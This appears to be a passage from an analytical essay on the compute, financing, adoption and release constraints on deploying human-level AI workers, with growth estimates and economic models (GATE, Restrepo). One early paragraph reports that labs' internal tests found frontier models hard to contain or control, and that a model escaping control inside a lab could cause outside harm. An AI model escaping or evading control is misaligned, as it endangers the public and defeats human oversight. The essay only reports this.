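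The compute needed to serve Mythos Preview may have contributed to its restriction. Anthropic was turning away ordinary use in April, and a general release of a very large model would have made the shortage worse. Fable 5 appeared about a month after the SpaceX deal. This evidence is circumstantial, and concern about hacking alone would explain the decision. The June withdrawal was more clearly not caused by a compute shortage, because Anthropic was already serving both models when the government stopped it. The limits on GPT-5.6 also came from a government request, not a lack of chips.

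None of these decisions slowed overall AI use much. Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.8 billion in the second quarter, more than in any earlier quarter, even though most of the withdrawal fell in that quarter. Customers could keep using older models or switch to a competitor's. But no amount of compute would have shortened the wait for tasks that only the newest models could do.

The next delay could last much longer. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Internal tests had shown these models were hard to contain or control, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases,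 and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would prevent wide deployment but still let a lab automate its own research, the smallest of the three scales of deployment. Anthropic acknowledged that this would not necessarily be safe, because a model that escapes control inside a lab could still do harm outside it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests limiting internal use as well, by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

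### How quickly firms put models to use

Businesses bought AI very quickly in 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was 14 times what it was a year earlier, and about 80% of it came from business customers who pay by usage. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for only $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than its revenue in the second quarter.

It is much less clear how much companies gained from AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings of less than 10% from AI. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive". The low savings suggest that many firms with access to a model had not yet found a way to use it to greatly change how they work. They do not prove that these companies hardly used AI, since a firm might use it to produce more for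 the same money.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would expect this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing a method, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing their habits to benefit from those products. Each stage has its own pace, and better models speed up only some of the work.

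Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electric power. Factory owners at first replaced steam engines with electric motors, left the rest of the factory as it was, and gained little. Large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings around the flow of production and changed how they trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and each new use needs testing. On this view, more chips would not help much, because the main limit is organisations' ability to change.

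Counting users can overstate adoption. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and the time they spent with it made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Similarly, a firm can buy subscriptions for all its staff long before it reorganises any department.

The main reply is that a human-level model might not require a firm to reorganise. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a company as a new employee does, reading its documents, using its software, and discussing the work with colleagues. Firms already know how to bring in remote staff, so they could start using AI workers without first redesigning jobs. Unlike an electric motor in a factory, an AI worker could also do some of the reorganising itself.

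AI agents can join software teams with few changes to how the teams work, and demand for them in programming grew fast enough to exhaust Anthropic's capacity. Software teams already keep their work in files an agent can read, test changes automatically, and review one another's code before using it. In most other office work, the necessary information is scattered across emails, old software and people's memories, and nobody has written a test for a good answer. A human-level model could ask colleagues for what it needed, as a new employee does. Current models do this badly, so the slow progress in Bain's survey may partly reflect the models' own limits.

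Firms don't give a new employee access to every account on the first day, and they would probably limit an AI worker's access too. Even if an AI worker could do the job, firms would have to decide who is responsible when it makes a serious mistake, and a hospital or a bank might need a regulator's approval before using it. Human-level AI would probably spread much faster than electric power did, but some firms would probably take years to trust it with important decisions.

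### What would change with a human-level model

The compute shortage would probably be worse for a human-level model than it was in 2026. Demand that year was about twice what Anthropic had planned for, and the company rented much of the missing capacity from a rival. A human-level model could attract ten times the expected demand within months, and Heim points out that nobody could serve a hundred times more users at short notice. A lab could respond by raising its prices, so that the first AI workers went to the employers who gained most from them, and by moving chips from research to serving customers.

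Renting from rivals would be less dependable. From early 2027, Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements with 90 days' notice. Anthropic also warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its compute, compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs". A supplier with its own human-level model would have a strong reason to do so. If Anthropic were the only lab with such a model, its suppliers might earn more by renting Anthropic every chip they could spare.

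Slow adoption would hold back a human-level model less than it held back the models of 2026, because employers would have less to reorganise. It would also matter less for research inside a lab, where staff already build their work around AI agents.

Release decisions are more likely to become stricter. A model that can do a professional's work unsupervised can also do harmful work unsupervised, and the June withdrawal showed that the US government can remove a model from the market within days. In 2026, older models could replace the withdrawn ones for most purposes, but not for the jobs that employers wanted a human-level model to do.

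A long delay before release would also ease the shortage of compute. At the recent growth rate, the world would have 1.6 times as much AI compute after six months and 2.6 times as much after a year.

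## How long it would take to reach a large share of the world's work

Even if every employer wanted AI workers and no regulator objected, building enough chips for AI to do a large share of the world's work would take time. One billion AI workers is a useful target for estimating how long. That is twice the 500 million assumed earlier for a large share of computer-based work, and more than a quarter of the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers.

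### From seven million AI workers to one billion

By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's hardware could run 7 million AI workers in autumn 2025. If that number grows g-fold a year, it reaches one billion after

years = ln(1,000 million ÷ 7 million) ÷ ln g

Sales of AI computing capacity have recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the roughly 140-fold growth needed to reach a large share of the world's work would take about 5.4 years, until early 2031. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would shorten the time to 3.3 years, until the beginning of 2029.

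Several labs could supply AI workers at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If its share was the same in the autumn, and other owners' chips could do as much of this work as OpenAI's, the world's AI compute could have run 47 to 70 million AI workers. But a human-level model might need ten times as much compute per worker as GPT-5 did, which would cut every starting number to a tenth.

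| Hardware and model | AI workers, autumn 2025 | Years to one billion at 2.5-fold growth | At 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 million | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| All AI compute | 47–70 million | 2.9–3.3 | 1.7–2.0 |
| OpenAI, ten times the compute per worker | 0.7 million | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| All AI compute, ten times the compute per worker | 4.7–7 million | 5.4–5.9 | 3.3–3.5 |

The tenfold case is not especially pessimistic. It corresponds to 1.5 AI workers per H100e, the ratio implied by Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 if customers paid $60 per million output tokens.

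The 4.6-fold rate is probably too high to project several years ahead, because it covers only one year. But neither rate includes better algorithms. If each year's improvements let the same chips run three times as many workers of a given ability, capacity would grow 7.5-fold a year and the world could run one billion GPT-5-sized workers in about a year and a half. Labs have usually used such improvements to build more capable models rather than to run more workers.

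The starting estimate is a larger source of error than the growth rate. At 2.5-fold annual growth, OpenAI alone would need 8.5 years from the low end of Epoch AI's interval (400,000 workers) but 1.3 years from the high end (300 million).

Experts surveyed about a related question expected faster growth. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how quickly digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would multiply after the first. The median answers were two years until their combined capacity for welfare equalled that of a million people, and five years until it equalled that of a billion. That is tenfold growth a year between the two dates, faster than chip production has grown. However, digital minds need not do any work, and the sample probably overrepresents people who take them seriously.

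### The power and money this would take

The table estimates what one billion AI workers would require. It assumes that OpenAI had 12.5% of the world's compute in autumn 2025, which means the world could run 56 million AI workers then, and that this capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. Each year, chips become about 1.4 times as energy-efficient and deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar, so the electrical capacity that new chips need grows 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8-fold and spending grows 2.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.7-fold. The estimates start from 11 gigawatts of new chips in 2025 and Epoch AI's figure of nearly $1 trillion for all AI capital spending in 2026.

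| Year | AI workers at year-end | With ten times the compute per worker | Power for new chips | Spending | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 170 million | 17 million | 20 GW | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2027 | 420 million | 42 million | 35 GW | $1.7 trillion | 1.4% |
| 2028 | 1.1 billion | 110 million | 63 GW | $2.8 trillion | 2.3% |
| 2029 | 2.6 billion | 260 million | 112 GW | $4.6 trillion | 3.9% |
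| 2030 | 6.6 billion | 660 million | 200 GW | $7.7 trillion | 6.4% |
| 2031 | 16 billion | 1.6 billion | 360 GW | $12.9 trillion | 11% |

The figures for 2027 are close to what builders and hyperscalers already plan. The 2028 figures would be hard to reach, since 63 gigawatts is more than even the optimistic forecast for 2027. By 2030 the trend looks implausible. Chip makers would have to produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year, about the most that ASML's lithography machines are likely to allow, and AI would take up about a quarter of what the world now invests. By 2031, AI chips running constantly would draw around 800 gigawatts, nearly a quarter of the world's present electricity use.

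In the central case, the world could therefore run one billion AI workers by late 2028, before the trend becomes implausible. If each worker needed ten times as much compute, the world would reach that number in 2031, when the trend will probably no longer hold.

Growth would continue even if the trend broke. If builders never added more than 50 gigawatts a year, the capacity added in 2028 would hold about 160 million H100e, and each later year's addition would hold 1.4 times as many as the one before. In the tenfold case, the number of AI workers would then reach one billion in mid-2034, about three years later than on the trend. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, construction would cost $1.6 trillion a year, or 1.3% of world output. This slower path is much easier to finance because most of the gain comes from better chips.

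These dates count from 2025, but the argument about deployment concerns the delay after a human-level model exists. If such a model appeared at the end of 2028 and could take over all the inference capacity then in use, there would be no further wait for chips in the central case. In the tenfold case, the world could run only 90 to 110 million AI workers at first. It would take another two and a half years to build enough chips if growth stayed on trend, or about five and a half if construction were slower.

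### Epoch AI's GATE model

The table treats growth in compute as given. In reality it depends on investment, and investment depends on what AI earns. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a simulation of the world economy that connects the two. It works in a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves hardware and software. Multiplying the chips' operations by the efficiency of the software gives what the model calls effective compute.
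2. Some effective compute goes into training. Once training passes a threshold, the share of tasks AI can do rises with the logarithm of training compute until it reaches 100%.
3. The rest runs digital workers. Their number on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one worker needs.
4. Digital workers, people, machines and natural resources together produce output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

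In the model described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), the cost of new compute rises more than quadratically with the pace of investment, and hardware loses about 30% of its capacity a year to wear and obsolescence. The paper cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for chip plants.

Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a year or two justifies a huge investment. Growth also speeds up early, and may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks.

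Potlogea and Ho don't believe the default forecast that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027. They added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who think automation might stop at 30% of tasks, and workers who cannot move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. When AI can do 40% of tasks, growth with all three obstacles is still 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

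These results depend on the model's assumptions that enough compute can automate any task and that software can replace people even in physical work, which would really require robots. The model also assumes that firms adopt AI without delay and that a single planner makes all investment decisions for the good of households, so no lender has to worry about a lab going bankrupt. However, it leaves out AI's contribution to science and technology outside computing, which would raise growth further.

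Actual AI investment in 2026 is about a twenty-fifth of the optimal amount for 2025 in the GATE model. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may fear regulation or taxes, or may know something the model leaves out, but they cannot fully explain the gap. GATE is good evidence that several trillion dollars a year could be worth spending if full automation were close, but weak evidence that anyone will lend the money, because its assumptions exclude most of the reasons lenders might refuse.

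### Restrepo's model of growth and wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks what the economy would look like at the end of such a process. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute keeps growing without limit.

In the model, work is either bottleneck or supplementary. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Growth can continue without more supplementary work, a category in which Restrepo tentatively includes work such as the arts and hospitality. Since the number of people is fixed, people alone cannot keep expanding bottleneck work, so the economy eventually uses AI for all of it. People may keep doing some supplementary work because automating it is not worth the compute.

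From then on, a worker is worth the compute that would replace them. If all work is bottleneck work, output is

output = A × (total compute + compute needed to replace all human workers)

where A is what one unit of compute produces. In the long run output grows at the same rate as compute, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

If AI workers start out as a minority, it would take a while for output to grow as fast as compute. Suppose one billion AI workers, able to do any job, joined 3.5 billion people of equal productivity. If compute and the number of AI workers then grew by 150% in a year, total work would rise by only a third, from the equivalent of 4.5 billion workers to 6 billion. Output growth would approach compute growth only once AI workers far outnumbered people.

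The wage cap follows from the same logic. No employer pays a person more than the compute that could do the job:

highest wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

At a rent of $17,000 a year per H100e and 15 AI workers on each, the cap on wages would be about $1,100 a year. If each worker needed ten times the compute, it would be about $11,000. Wages would not fall to those levels at once, because employers would compete for the chips. If an H100e could replace 15 professionals and there were far too few chips to meet demand, its rent would rise until AI cost nearly as much as the professionals did. Wages would then fall as the supply of chips grew. A steep, lasting rise in chip rents after a human-level model arrived would therefore be a sign that compute was limiting its deployment.

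In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that he assumes compute will keep growing without explaining who pays for it. If AI costs much more than people at first and becomes cheaper only slowly, nobody has a reason to buy the chips, and compute could level off before AI takes over the bottleneck work. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that compute and labour are enough to sustain growth, since materials such as rare earths might run short.

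Thompson and colleagues highlight Restrepo's result that if a shortage of compute limits automation, wages adjust gradually as chips arrive. If chips are plentiful and the limit is AI's abilities, wages can change abruptly once a model can do the job.

### Tasks that resist automation

The main objection to both models is that people may still do some of the necessary work. In that case, adding AI workers would soon stop raising output, however many chips there are. GATE includes this effect by treating tasks as complements, so that a shortage of one reduces the value of the others.

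Its default settings make it possible to calculate how severe the effect is. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of tasks, and AI workers on those tasks are free and unlimited. If people all move to the remaining tasks, the economy's effective supply of labour is multiplied by

(1 − f)^−2.54

If people cannot change tasks, the exponent is −1.54.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Gain in effective labour if people move | If people cannot move |
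|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 90% | 350-fold | 35-fold |

More chips cannot raise these upper limits. While AI can do only 30% of tasks, the world would get little benefit from billions of AI workers and would have no reason to pay for them. The last few tasks matter most, because going from 50% to 90% raises the limit 60-fold if people can move to other tasks. A shortage of chips would therefore do the most harm when AI can do nearly everything.

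Even a 2.5-fold gain is very large by historical standards, so Potlogea and Ho think economists exaggerate this objection. But their conclusion depends on the share of automatable tasks continuing to rise. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If compute eventually stops growing, people keep those jobs as long as automating them is expensive enough. If compute grows forever, people keep them only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate.

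Checking AI's work could be another such task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, limits growth. This seems too pessimistic for programming, where software can run many of the tests. The argument is more convincing for work where somebody has to accept legal responsibility for the result, because a person still has to sign however capable the model is.

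### Whether automated AI research would be short of compute

AI could loosen the limits on its own deployment by finding ways to run models with less compute. In a review of GATE, the economist Ben Golub highlights that software improvements, unlike hardware improvements, help immediately and on every chip. If AIs doing research at a lab halved the compute each AI worker needs, the world could run twice as many AI workers on its existing chips.

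The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues estimates how fast this could go. It measures the returns to research by r, where a value above 1 means that each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make the next improvement come sooner. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research, that software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months, and that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings then take

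4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as now. Nine doublings also multiply efficiency by 512. If all of that gain went into reducing the compute each AI worker needs, the hardware that could run 7 million AI workers could run 3.6 billion.

This is an estimate of what would happen if nothing else got in the way. The data behind r measure how efficiently labs train models, and no one knows whether the cost of running them responds to research in the same way. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where progress would slow down. Compute also grew rapidly while past research was being done, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips.

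The last problem is the most relevant here, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually stops progress however many researchers there are. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

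Suppose a lab's research labour grows 100-fold while its compute stays the same, and the two start with equal weight. The effective research effort would change as follows:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used much more of it per employee. With compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58. They then assumed that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models, and used the number of such experiments a lab can afford as the input instead. Models grew faster than chips became cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, effectively zero.

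The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that all four companies used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Calculating the price of compute another way also reduces the first result from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the crucial value of 1.

The most important question is whether small experiments can predict what works in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a lab can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-sized run. Scaling laws show that some results carry over to larger models, and better researchers, human or AI, might find more that do. But some inventions, including the transformer (the design behind current language models), work much better at large scale than at small scale, so small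 tests would understate their benefits.

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make it worthwhile to train larger models, which need larger experiments, so they would not remove the compute bottleneck by themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks, although all three draw on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion may be too easy to meet.

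A middle outcome seems most likely. AI researchers would find many savings that need little compute to test, such as faster code for running existing models, and these are the ones that matter for deployment. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1%. Discoveries that make models more capable probably need larger experiments, so they would depend more on the supply of chips.

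### Faster chip, power and factory production

AI could also speed up hardware production, for example by designing better chips or planning construction. Eventually robots could build the plants. These gains would come more slowly than gains from better software, because a new design improves only the chips made afterwards. On the 2.5-fold trend, the world would have 137 million H100e at the end of 2027 and add about 208 million in 2028. If AI doubled the performance of every chip made in 2028, the year-end stock would be 553 million instead of 345 million, or 60% more. A software improvement of the same size would double the whole stock's output immediately.

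Faster construction would not quickly increase the supply of chips either. If AI shortened the construction of a chip plant from two and a half years to 15 months, the first extra chips would still arrive more than a year after the decision to build. The plant would also need lithography machines from ASML, whose suppliers would have to expand. Chan and colleagues leave the hardware loop out of their main analysis for this reason, though they expect robots that automate chip production to make an intelligence explosion more likely.

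In some places, AI could help expand the power supply sooner than chip production. It could help utilities use existing lines more fully and prepare permit applications, but it cannot shorten public hearings or avoid the time needed to build transformer factories. Robots would have to be built in large numbers before they could add much labour, and the factories that make them face the same delays. These feedbacks could raise growth considerably in the 2030s, but they are unlikely to change how many AI workers the world can run in the first two years after a human-level model arrives.

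### How the answer differs between the three scales

Hardware hardly limits the number of AI workers a lab could use for its own research. At 1.5 workers per H100e, 100,000 AI researchers would need about 67,000 H100e, less than 2% of what OpenAI used on average in 2026. A lab could start them on the day training ended. How much they would speed up research is far less certain, because it depends on whether labour can replace the compute used for experiments. If it can, progress could accelerate within months, but otherwise research would go little faster than the lab's supply of chips allowed.

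Limited compute would delay the deployment of tens of millions of AI workers by between zero and about two years. By the central estimate, OpenAI's and Anthropic's inference chips could already have run 45 million in 2026. If each H100-equivalent ran only 1.5 workers, those chips could have run about 4.5 million. Reaching 30 million would then take 1.4 years if the labs' compute grew fourfold a year, or 2.1 years if it grew 2.5-fold. Most of that growth is already under contract, so the hardware would probably be in place for a model that arrived in 2028 or later.

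Compute and capital could cause a long delay only in reaching a large share of the world's computer-based work. If the trend continues, the world could run 500 million AI workers by early 2028 in the central case, and by late 2030 if each worker needed ten times as much compute. Slower construction would add nearly two years to the second date. If each worker needed a hundred times as much compute, the world could not run even one billion until well into the 2030s without large gains in software. Organisations would be slow to find work for so many AI workers in any case, which would give chip makers some of the time they need.
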